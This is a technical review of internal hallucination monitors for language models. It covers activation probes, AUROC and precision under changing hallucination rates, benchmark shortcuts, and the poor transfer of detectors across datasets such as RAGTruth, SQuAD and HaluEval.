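# Deploying internal hallucination monitors under distribution shift

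## What an internal hallucination monitor is and what can change after it is tested

Some of what a large language model writes is false but reads exactly like the rest. A *hallucination* is output that the model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. An internal hallucination monitor is a detector that uses the numbers the model computes while writing to score how likely the text is to be wrong. Developers build and test a monitor on one collection of labelled answers, then run it on answers from real use. Any difference between the two sets of answers is a *distribution shift*, and it can make the test results a poor guide to how the monitor performs in real use.

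The idea in its present form largely dates from April 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's internal state. They suggested that a system could flag statements scored as false, or delete them and generate new ones. Deleting them is riskier, because a correct statement wrongly scored as false disappears without the reader knowing.

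Studies define hallucination differently. Azaria and Mitchell looked for false statements, regardless of any source the model had been given. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, included every kind of error, even failures of common sense. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, counted a response as hallucinated if the retrieved documents failed to support any part of it. A monitor can only reproduce the labels its builders gave it, so a good result under one definition is little evidence that the monitor will work under another.

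### One answer, from prompt to gate

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Connecticut, and the model replies that it is Hartford, an iconic city (the example is from Orgad and colleagues). For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector, or long list of numbers. These vectors are called *activations*, or hidden states. The two models in Azaria and Mitchell's study each had 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in every layer, so the builders of a monitor must first decide which layers and tokens to read.

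Which token the monitor reads matters a good deal. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated output scores higher than a random correct one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.71 from the last token of the reply and 0.85 from the tokens of the answer itself ("Hartford"). A monitor can also read the activations before the model generates the answer, a setting that *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) calls "to-be-generated". There is less agreement on which layer to read. For one model, Azaria and Mitchell found that the 20th layer worked best on their own dataset but the 28th worked best on sentences the model had written, and they had no explanation for the change.

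The next step is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used the common linear form:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector of one token at the chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until the labelled hallucinations score high and the correct text scores low, and both then stay fixed. The probe therefore measures how far each activation lies along a single direction learned from the training data.

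The labels are imperfect too. Obeso and colleagues made theirs by having a language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in long answers. When they planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, this procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

A long answer contains hundreds of tokens, so the monitor has to pool them. Obeso and colleagues give each name or date the highest score among its tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues average the activation vectors over the response and apply the probe once, while *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) combines token scores into one score for the answer. If one high-scoring token is enough to raise the alarm, a longer answer has more chances to trigger it, so a shift in answer length alone can change the alarm rate.

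The monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a *threshold*. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, rejects a universal threshold and recommends that operators choose one for each deployment, using labelled examples to weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed hallucinations. These examples form a *calibration set*, a term that also covers data used to turn raw scores into probabilities.

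The system's designers choose what the alarm does. The system can annotate the doubtful passage, or it can send the answer to a slower check, such as a document search or a human reviewer. In a *cascade*, a fast detector decides the clear cases and forwards the unclear ones to such a check. The system can also abstain. In a demonstration by Obeso and colleagues, it stops generating as soon as any token's score passes the threshold and gives the user a reply such as "I don't know". A *gate* is a rule that withholds, replaces or reroutes an answer based on the score.

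Some monitors use other internal signals, such as attention patterns, which record how heavily the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. Lookback Lens, a method described in *LEMON* (2026), treats a token as more suspect if the model attended mainly to its own answer so far and little to the prompt. Other monitors use sparse autoencoders. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains, these are separate networks that re-express an activation vector as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once, and people can often interpret those entries. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found entries that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and *HalluSAE* (2026) uses such entries to detect hallucinations. Monitors often feed these signals into the same sort of small classifier. For instance, *Attention Sinks as Internal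 Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a logistic regression, which has the form of the linear probe above, to features of the attention maps.

This kind of monitoring needs access to the model's internals, and Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, conclude that it suits in-house teams better than outside validators. Outsiders often rely on *output-based uncertainty*, estimated from token probabilities or disagreement among sampled answers. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid the need for the original model's internals by feeding the finished answer to a second, openly available model and applying the probe to that model's activations.

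### How to measure a monitor

Two figures describe a monitor at a given threshold. *Recall* is the share of hallucinated outputs that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged. AUROC covers all thresholds at once, so it is convenient for comparing methods but not very informative about any one threshold. With Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long factual answers had an AUROC of 0.90, but it caught only 72% of the invented entities at a 10% false-positive rate.

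For a gate the more telling figure is *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are in fact hallucinated. If the gate withholds an answer, precision is the chance that the answer deserved it. It depends on the *hallucination rate*, the share of all outputs that are hallucinated whether or not the monitor flags them. Writing r for that rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

precision = rR / (rR + (1 − r)F)

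R and F describe the detector at its threshold, but r comes from the traffic.

### What can change

The most familiar shift is in the inputs. A company may build a monitor on short trivia questions and then attach it to an assistant that gives long answers about medicine. The model is the same, but the subject, length and format all affect its activations. Azaria and Mitchell tested a mild version of this shift by training probes on five topics and testing them on a sixth. Their best probe for Llama 2 was right on 92% of statements about cities and 69% of statements about chemical elements. Orgad and colleagues later found that probes often transfer poorly between tasks that differ more.

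The hallucination rate can also change while hallucinated and non-hallucinated outputs each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this *label shift*. Their motivating example is medical diagnosis. During an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. Similarly, improving a language model's document search might remove most unsupported answers, while those that remain look much like the earlier ones.

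The kinds of error a model makes can also change after its monitor is tested. Obeso and colleagues designed their monitor to detect invented entities, and they point out that many errors instead assert a false relation between real ones. For example, a legal assistant might invent court cases until its developers add a citation search. Its remaining errors could then be real cases credited with rulings they never contained, which give the monitor no fabricated name to detect. Even on trivia questions, some patterns of error are easier to recognise from activations than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers from activations. Across four models, the probes identified questions that drew many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one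 wrong answer. Because the probes predicted the type of error and not whether an answer was wrong, this is only indirect evidence that a monitor built on scattered guesses could do worse on mistakes the model makes consistently.

Finally, the model may change. A probe's weights apply to particular positions in one model's activation vectors, and retraining can change what those positions represent. Smaller changes, such as a different numeric precision (the format in which the computer stores the numbers), can also make a probe perform worse. Rathmayr and colleagues tie each probe to one model, one layer and one precision. When they accidentally mismatched the precision during development, AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16.

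In deployment, these changes rarely happen alone. A new model version, for example, will probably change the activations, the hallucination rate and the mix of errors together.

### One detector at two hallucination rates

Both columns assume 1,000 answers and a monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Only the hallucination rate differs. The recall and false-positive rate are close to what Obeso and colleagues report for their best probes on long text, although they counted entities, not whole answers.

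| | 30% hallucination rate | 3% hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 300 | 30 |
| Correct answers | 700 | 970 |
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 210 | 21 |
| Correct answers flagged | 70 | 97 |
| All alarms | 280 | 118 |
| Precision | 75% | 18% |

At the higher hallucination rate, three alarms in four are right, but at the lower rate, a gate that withholds every flagged answer blocks 97 correct answers along with 21 hallucinated ones. The detector is the same at both rates, and so is its AUROC, which compares one hallucinated output with one correct output and doesn't depend on how common each is. To get back to 75% precision while still catching the 21 hallucinations, the monitor could raise only 7 false alarms among 970 correct answers, a false-positive rate of about 0.7%. A higher threshold may reach that figure, but it would normally reduce recall.

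Something similar happened when Rathmayr and colleagues applied one probe to real responses from six models, whose hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. On the two models with rates near 10%, AUROC was 0.81 and 0.82, against an average of 0.86 over all six. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped much more. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it was about 0.40 on each of those two models, compared with 0.76 on all the responses pooled. Part of that drop comes from the lower hallucination rate alone, as in the worked example, where F1 falls from 0.72 to 0.28 with the same detector and threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore advise anyone whose hallucination rate differs from their benchmark's to set a new threshold.

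### Ranking failure and threshold failure

A monitor can fail after a shift in two ways. In a *ranking failure*, it no longer scores wrong outputs above right ones, so any threshold flags roughly equal shares of good and bad answers. Fixing this requires new training data or another detector. In a *threshold failure*, the monitor still ranks outputs correctly, but the old threshold no longer gives the intended rate of alarms or misses. This is easier to fix, because operators only need to label some recent answers and move the threshold.

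In the founding study, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on simple true-or-false statements and tested them on 245 sentences that the language model had written itself. AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 56% to 64%. High scores mean *true* in this study, the reverse of the score above, and the threshold was so low that the monitor accepted about 70% of the sentences when fewer than half were true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences, about 74, to choose new thresholds, which were between 0.81 and 0.91. Accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to between 65% and 71%. A few dozen labels therefore recovered a useful part of the lost accuracy, though an AUROC in that range limits what any threshold can do.

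A change in the number of alarms can come from a change in the hallucination rate or in the monitor's accuracy, and the count alone does not show which. In the worked example, alarms fell from 280 to 118 per 1,000 answers when the hallucination rate dropped from 30% to 3%. If recall is still 70% and the false-positive rate is still 10%, the new hallucination rate r can be calculated from the count: 0.118 = 0.70r + 0.10(1 − r), so r = 0.03. The method of Lipton and colleagues generalises this calculation, and it assumes that hallucinated answers and correct answers each still look as they did before. But if the hallucination rate had stayed at 30% and recall had fallen to 16%, the monitor would also have raised 118 alarms, 48 on hallucinated answers and 70 on correct ones, and it would have missed 252 hallucinations. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to label a sample of recent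 answers, including answers that the monitor did not flag.

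## Benchmark audits and tests on unfamiliar datasets

A detector can score well on a benchmark without recognising errors. If one kind of task produces most of the hallucinations, a detector that only recognises the task will still get a good AUROC, but it will be useless in an assistant that performs only that task. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts by comparing detectors with deliberately crude rules. They have also tested detectors built on one dataset on another without changing them, and most ranked answers little better than chance.

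### A rule that uses only the type of task

RAGTruth is a benchmark of 17,790 responses that six language models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators marked the parts that the material did not support. The models answered everyday questions from short texts, summarised news stories, and described businesses from JSON records.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) checked how much of the accuracy reported on RAGTruth came from differences between these tasks. It mainly tested ReDeEP, then the leading method on the benchmark. ReDeEP raises its hallucination score when the model gives little attention to the supplied material, and when the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's stored knowledge, strongly change its internal state.

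On answers from Llama-2-7B, the version of ReDeEP that scores individual tokens had an AUROC of 0.733. Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule had an AUROC of 0.712 without using anything from the answer or the activations.

The published figures are enough to reconstruct this result. They fit a test set of 150 answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers, a recall R of 54.4%, and 27 of the 224 correct ones, a false-positive rate F of 12.1%. When a detector has only two possible scores and ties count as half, its AUROC is:

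AUROC = 1/2 + (R − F)/2 = 0.5 + (0.544 − 0.121)/2 ≈ 0.712

Within each task, ReDeEP did much worse. Its AUROC was 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, where it ranked pairs of answers in the wrong order more often than not. The pooled score can exceed all three because about 73% of the pairs used to compute AUROC on this test set contain answers from two different tasks. A detector can get most of those pairs right just by giving business descriptions higher scores. The pattern held for Llama-2-13B, where the rule scored 0.809 and ReDeEP scored 0.818.

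A probe can easily pick up the type of task. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations to recognise the JSON task, and it did so perfectly (AUROC 1.0). This shows that the information is available, not that any particular hallucination detector relies on it. The scores within each task are better evidence of such reliance, and they are still consistent with a modest real signal. A linear probe on the same model scored 0.690 on questions, 0.656 on business descriptions and 0.638 on summaries, compared with 0.795 on all tasks pooled. A developer who saw only the pooled score would greatly overestimate how well that probe would work in a product that only summarises. Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame the benchmark for this, since its creators reported their own results task by task.

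### Answers the model did not write

Another shortcut comes from how benchmark builders obtain wrong answers. Writing a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question in advance takes less work than collecting and checking a model's own mistakes. The monitored model then reads the prepared answers and generates nothing, a set-up known as teacher forcing. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and classed four of them as teacher-forced, with the answer text placed in the prompt.

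One baseline tests how well wording alone can identify hallucinated answers. It measures how similar the hallucinated answer's vocabulary is to the reference answer's, giving more weight to distinctive words, and doesn't use the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT generated; 0.89 on a legal dataset; 0.71 on MedHallu, a medical dataset; and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

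The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because the baseline uses the reference answer and a monitor in real use doesn't have one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reply that the prompts in these datasets contain the reference, so the activations can encode it too. But not every probe benefits from this. Azaria and Mitchell's detector, SAPLMA, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu's new probe, DRIFT, which they trained on the differences between activations at several layers, scored 0.96.

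They then reran DRIFT on HaluEval questions with answers that the model generated itself, and AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is stronger evidence than the text baseline because a deployed monitor sees only the model's own answers. The leaked answer may not explain the whole drop, though, because errors that a model makes unprompted may also be harder to detect than errors that ChatGPT wrote on request.

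Some probes did well on data that Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as freely generated. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. But the paper gives two values for the text baseline on HaluBench, 0.77 in its main results and about 0.50 in a diagram. If 0.77 is right, wording could account for a good part of the probes' success there too.

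On RAGTruth, the same two probes scored at chance, with 0.47 for DRIFT and 0.46 for SAPLMA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results list one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Their conclusion that all activation-based detection fails on RAGTruth is therefore too strong. Llama-3.3-70B also isn't one of the six models that generated RAGTruth's answers, so its activations came from processing other models' text, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues could probe Llama-2-7B on its own answers.

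### Running a detector unchanged on another dataset

An audit shows what a detector's benchmark score may have measured on the original data. In a transfer test, researchers train a detector on one dataset, freeze its weights and use it to score answers from another dataset, to measure how much of its performance remains.

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues ran an early and influential set of these tests on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, pronoun resolution and film reviews. Their probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that the models encode several notions of truth, each tied to a different skill, and advised caution in deploying trained error detectors.

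They compared transferred probes with a score computed from token probabilities, which needs no training. On tasks that needed different skills, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the probes did no better than this score. Subtracting the token score's AUROC from the probe's shows how much the probe adds, and the correction can be large. On mathematics questions answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probability of the least confident token in the answer gave an AUROC of 0.89. A transferred probe that scored 0.80 there would be 0.09 worse than the token score, even though 0.80 looks good on its own. On a dataset of ambiguous pronouns, the token score reached only 0.61, so a probe that scored 0.80 would add 0.19.

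Dubanowska and colleagues tested transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama-2-7B, a linear probe that had scored 0.795 on RAGTruth scored 0.514 on SQuAD. A random forest, which can learn nonlinear boundaries, scored 0.503, and a probe on sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.485. SAPLMA did best, at 0.552. Linear probes on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5 Mini did just as poorly, scoring 0.504 and 0.510. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the one most like SQuAD, didn't help either. The linear probe on Llama-2-7B then scored 0.509.

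A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686 there with Llama-2-7B, so the activations contained a usable signal that the RAGTruth probe failed to detect. Transfer was at least as bad in the other direction, where a SQuAD probe scored 0.448 on RAGTruth.

ReDeEP has no trained probe, but it tunes settings, such as which attention heads to use, separately for each dataset. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B on another dataset, Dolly, was 0.50, compared with 0.62 after tuning on Dolly. Checking only recall would have missed this failure. Recall was 87% in both cases, because the threshold was low enough to catch most hallucinations even when the ranking was poor. With settings tuned on Dolly, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.72 on RAGTruth. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the task-type rule alone scores between 0.71 and 0.73 for Llama-3-8B.

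Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a DRIFT probe on each of their six datasets and tested every probe on every dataset with Llama-3.3-70B. Across the 30 pairs in which the training and test datasets differed, the average AUROC was 0.50. The best result, 0.725, came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. They attribute it to the two datasets having the same format, but they classify HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as freely generated. RAGTruth is also classified as freely generated, yet transfer from RAGTruth to HaluBench was the worst of all, at 0.307. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much performance a good probe loses, because these probes were weak even on the datasets they were trained on. DRIFT scored only 0.640 on HaluEval after training on HaluEval, compared with 0.96 in the main results, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain the difference.

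### Hallucination neurons in law, science and code

Some detectors use individual neurons rather than whole activation vectors. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers were enough to predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the procedure in six domains with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the length of its output weight vector, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving a small set of neurons.

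Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. The gap appeared in every model and ranged from 0.160 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5 Mini. Classifiers trained on trivia scored 0.861 on trivia, 0.634 on moral judgements, 0.582 on legal questions and 0.510 on finding vulnerabilities in code. Transfer was poor both to and from code, and even classifiers trained on code scored only 0.585 on held-out code.

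Law and science were the exception. Science classifiers scored 0.722 on legal questions, and legal classifiers scored 0.698 on science. With Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.845 and 0.873, close to those of classifiers trained on the target domain. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects depend on structured logical reasoning. But both datasets are multiple-choice tests, so the classifiers may have transferred because the answers had the same format.

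| Study | Detector and model | Built on | Tested on | AUROC on its own dataset | AUROC on the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Linear probe, Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Linear probe, Llama-3-8B | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.700 | 0.504 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Linear probe, Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | RAGTruth | 0.686 | 0.448 |
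| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | DRIFT, Llama-3.3-70B | HaluEval | HaluBench | 0.640 | 0.725 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | DRIFT, Llama-3.3-70B | RAGTruth | HaluBench | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Neurons, mean of five models | Trivia | Law | 0.861 | 0.582 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Neurons, mean of five models | Science | Law | 0.802 | 0.722 |

Some detectors did clearly worse than chance. A code classifier for Nemotron-4B scored 0.210 on moral judgements, meaning it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. Flipping its scores would raise the result to 0.790, but an operator would need labelled answers from the new domain to know to do this. A gate that used this detector unflipped would withhold mostly correct answers.

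Vaddi and Vaddi attribute these reversals to neurons that predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. That is possible, but many of their tasks permit only two or three answers, so a classifier could produce the same pattern by recognising the answer instead of detecting hallucination. Suppose a model is usually mistaken when it calls code vulnerable and usually correct when it calls an action immoral. A classifier that had only learned to recognise unfavourable verdicts would then do well on code and score below chance on ethics. Some test sets also had as few as 26 examples, so individual extreme scores deserve little weight.

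The claim that each domain has its own hallucination neurons needs a similar caution. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either run were selected by both. Two domains could therefore yield rather different lists even if the underlying signal were the same. Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons may be useful indicators, but this experiment gives no sign that they cause the errors. The finding that the classifiers fail to transfer holds whether or not each domain has its own neurons, and whether or not those neurons cause errors.

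### The geometry of a failed transfer

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a geometric account of why linear probes transfer so badly. They worked with prepared correct and hallucinated answers from three datasets, TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset they averaged the activation vectors of the correct answers to get a centre μ₀, and those of the hallucinated answers to get μ₁. The difference between the two centres is the *mean shift*:

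δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Scoring each answer only by its position along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Training a classifier on the activations with that direction removed gave 0.499, about chance. A standard linear probe on all dimensions reached 0.952.

The probe beats the plain mean shift, δ, because some dimensions vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to hallucination. Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for this by using the direction w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A version designed for limited data reached 0.920. The correction helps on the original dataset, but distribution shift can then harm performance by changing Σ as well as δ.

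To compare directions from different datasets, Lee and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(δ_A, δ_B) = (δ_A · δ_B) / (‖δ_A‖ ‖δ_B‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The reported absolute cosine between directions from different datasets averaged about 0.12, an angle of roughly 83 degrees. Directions from two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category, had a cosine of 0.85, or about 32 degrees.

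A rough calculation shows how this affects AUROC. Along its own direction, a dataset's two classes were about 1.5 standard deviations apart on average. If the classes followed bell curves of equal width, that separation would give an AUROC of about 0.86, close to the measured 0.834. Along another dataset's direction, the separation is multiplied by the cosine between the two directions, which leaves 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18 standard deviations if the spread is similar. That gives an AUROC of about 0.55, or 0.45 if the cosine is negative and the ranking reverses. Dubanowska and colleagues measured roughly these scores between RAGTruth and SQuAD, although real activations don't follow exact bell curves and Lee and colleagues studied other datasets.

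The direct check covered only six transfers, across which AUROC rose with the cosine, with a correlation of 0.86. Each pair of datasets has the same cosine in both transfer directions, so the six points have only three distinct cosine values. The result fits the geometric account but gives little evidence of how well the cosine would predict transfer elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues argue that the directions differ because each dataset contains a different type of hallucination, and they cite the high cosine between the two halves of TruthfulQA as evidence. Those halves share a type of hallucination, but they also share a source, a format and a labelling method, which could also explain the high cosine. Lee and colleagues did rule out answer length as a shortcut, since it gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 on its own. Wording is harder to rule out, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu got 0.69 on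 TruthfulQA from text similarity.

In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed who wrote the answers. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on prepared answers reached an AUROC of 0.943. The mean-shift direction from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on 817 model-generated answers. The direction learned from the generated answers was almost at right angles to the original (cosine −0.095). The size of the drop is uncertain, because the pilot covers one model and one dataset and compares a full probe with a single direction. It is still a serious practical warning, because the subject matter hadn't changed. Azaria and Mitchell's older probes kept some of their ranking ability when they moved from prepared statements to sentences the model had written, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

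Lee and colleagues also tried to repair transferred probes with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset. With Mistral-7B, the adapted probes averaged 0.703 over six transfers, ranging from 0.641 to 0.746, while probes built for each target dataset averaged 0.931. Adaptation therefore closed less than half of the gap between chance and the in-domain score, although they describe it as rapid recovery. The comparison also lacks a new probe trained only on the same 500 examples. Such a probe would be a strong baseline, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that new probes came close to their best performance with 250 labels on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B. Without that comparison, a team with 500 labels has no good reason to start from the old probe.

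### Labels, formats and model size

Moving from one benchmark to another changes the labelling rule as well as the material. RAGTruth's annotators looked for any claim that the source did not support. For SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare each answer with a reference answer. Vaddi and Vaddi matched text against an answer key, so a wrong moral judgement counted as a hallucination. Some of the accuracy that a monitor loses on a new benchmark may therefore come from the change in labelling rule.

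Random labelling mistakes can't explain scores near 0.5, however. If the two classes are equally common and a fraction e of the labels in each is wrong at random, a true AUROC of A appears as:

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would still score 0.74. About 48% would have to be wrong to lower its score to 0.51. The SQuAD labels can't be that bad, because a probe trained on them reached 0.686. A systematic difference between the two definitions of hallucination could still explain a score that low. Labelling the same answers under both definitions would test this.

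Format is similarly confounded with content. A legal test and a trivia test differ in subject, but they can also differ in prompt length, the number of permitted answers, and whether the model writes a sentence or picks a letter. A company that moves a monitor from trivia to law within the same chat format faces a milder change than these experiments test.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and 2024. Vaddi and Vaddi found no consistent relation between model size and the transfer gap within that range. Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that detection on the original dataset generally improved with size, with AUROCs rising from about 0.87 to 0.98 on TruthfulQA. They did not measure transfer across those sizes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes transferred no better at 70 billion parameters than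 on small models, but weak scores on their own datasets make that result hard to interpret. It is still unknown whether much larger models represent errors more uniformly.

The choice of layer may also have worsened the results. Dubanowska and colleagues tested on SQuAD using the layer that worked best on RAGTruth, and a layer chosen for stability across several datasets might have done better. They say their findings don't show that transfer is impossible, and some monitors have kept useful accuracy on medical and mathematical text. But a high AUROC on one benchmark gives an operator almost no information about whether their monitor will stay accurate on other datasets.

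## Experiments on building monitors that transfer to new material

Some monitors still perform above chance on new material. One probe, trained mostly on long factual answers, ranked errors in medical advice and mathematics about as well as it did in those answers. Another, trained on general-knowledge questions, kept nearly all of its accuracy on biomedical ones. Researchers have tried four ways to improve transfer: more varied training data, features that contain less about the question, signals with a tested causal role in the model's answer, and a few labels from the new setting. In many of these experiments, training and test conditions differ less than in the experiments where monitors fell to near chance, so some of the successes look bigger than they are.

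### Broader training data

Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many of their own. For most of the new prompts, they had a language model list 1,000 narrow topics in fields such as law, medicine, engineering and history, then write 20 questions on each. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with references, and the background to famous court cases.

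The monitored models answered these prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each name, date, quantity and citation in the answers "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. Claude sometimes flagged text that wasn't in the answer, so they discarded any span that didn't match the answer word for word.

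Each token then took the label of its entity, and tokens outside any entity counted as correct. This is a little too strict, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss penalises each token's score separately, with ten times the weight on tokens inside entities. The span loss uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting the weight from the token loss to the span loss. The probe therefore learns from every token at first, but by the end it needs only one high score in each false entity. The full training set had about 25,000 answers from five models, including some short answers to trivia questions.

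The table gives the results for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The last column shows the best of three output-based scores. One of these is semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

| Test set | Material | Probe AUROC | Probe recall at a 10% false-positive rate | Best output-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
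| LongFact | Long factual answers, as in training | 0.87 | 65% | 0.71 |
| HealthBench | Long medical answers | 0.87 | 65% | 0.65 |
| MATH | Solutions to mathematics problems | 0.86 | 69% | 0.79 |

HealthBench was not part of the training data, but it is a fairly easy test of transfer. Medicine was one of the training topics, and Obeso and colleagues removed multi-turn conversations, prompts in other languages and refusals, so what remained looked a lot like the training prompts. The same pipeline also labelled both datasets. If it tends to mark true but obscure names as "Insufficient Information", a probe can learn to flag obscure names, and doing so would raise its score on HealthBench too.

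The label checks give some sign that the probes have learned some of the labeling pipeline's mistakes. A human annotator agreed with the pipeline on 84% of 50 entities. If 16% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would score only 0.84, by the label-error formula applied earlier to SQuAD. The linear probe scored 0.87 on both long-form datasets, and a stronger version, which also trains small adapters inside the language model, scored 0.90 and 0.91. The other possible explanation is that the true error rate is below 16%, which a sample of 50 easily allows.

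The output-based scores did worse on HealthBench than on LongFact, so the medical answers weren't simply easier to judge. But those scores weren't trained on the pipeline's labels, so the contrast fits both explanations. Having clinicians independently label a few hundred HealthBench entities would help to decide between them.

MATH is better evidence because its labels come from a different procedure. A language model judged whether the final answer to each of 500 problems was right, and each solution's probe score was the highest score of any token in it. The probe reached 0.86, although it was trained to find invented names and dates and there is no obvious reason this should transfer to algebra. The score might reflect solution length, since longer solutions tend to have a higher maximum token score and usually come from harder problems. Measuring how well length alone predicts wrong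 answers would test this. The probe's advantage over output-based methods also depended on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.852 on MATH and the linear probe scored 0.845.

The adapters helped less on material further from the training data. They raised AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B by 0.04 on LongFact but by only 0.01 on MATH, where recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 69% to 65%.

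### Long answers and short answers

Labelling long answers is expensive, so it would be convenient to train monitors on trivia and deploy them on long text. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using several training-set sizes and three random seeds for each. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes. On long answers, trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers at every training size, so more trivia didn't close the gap.

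A likely reason is that a long answer contains many short facts, so training on long answers covers much of what a trivia probe needs. Trivia answers don't include cases like the tenth date in a biography, which the model generates after several paragraphs of its own claims. The trivia test also had unusually few borderline cases, because it included only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five.

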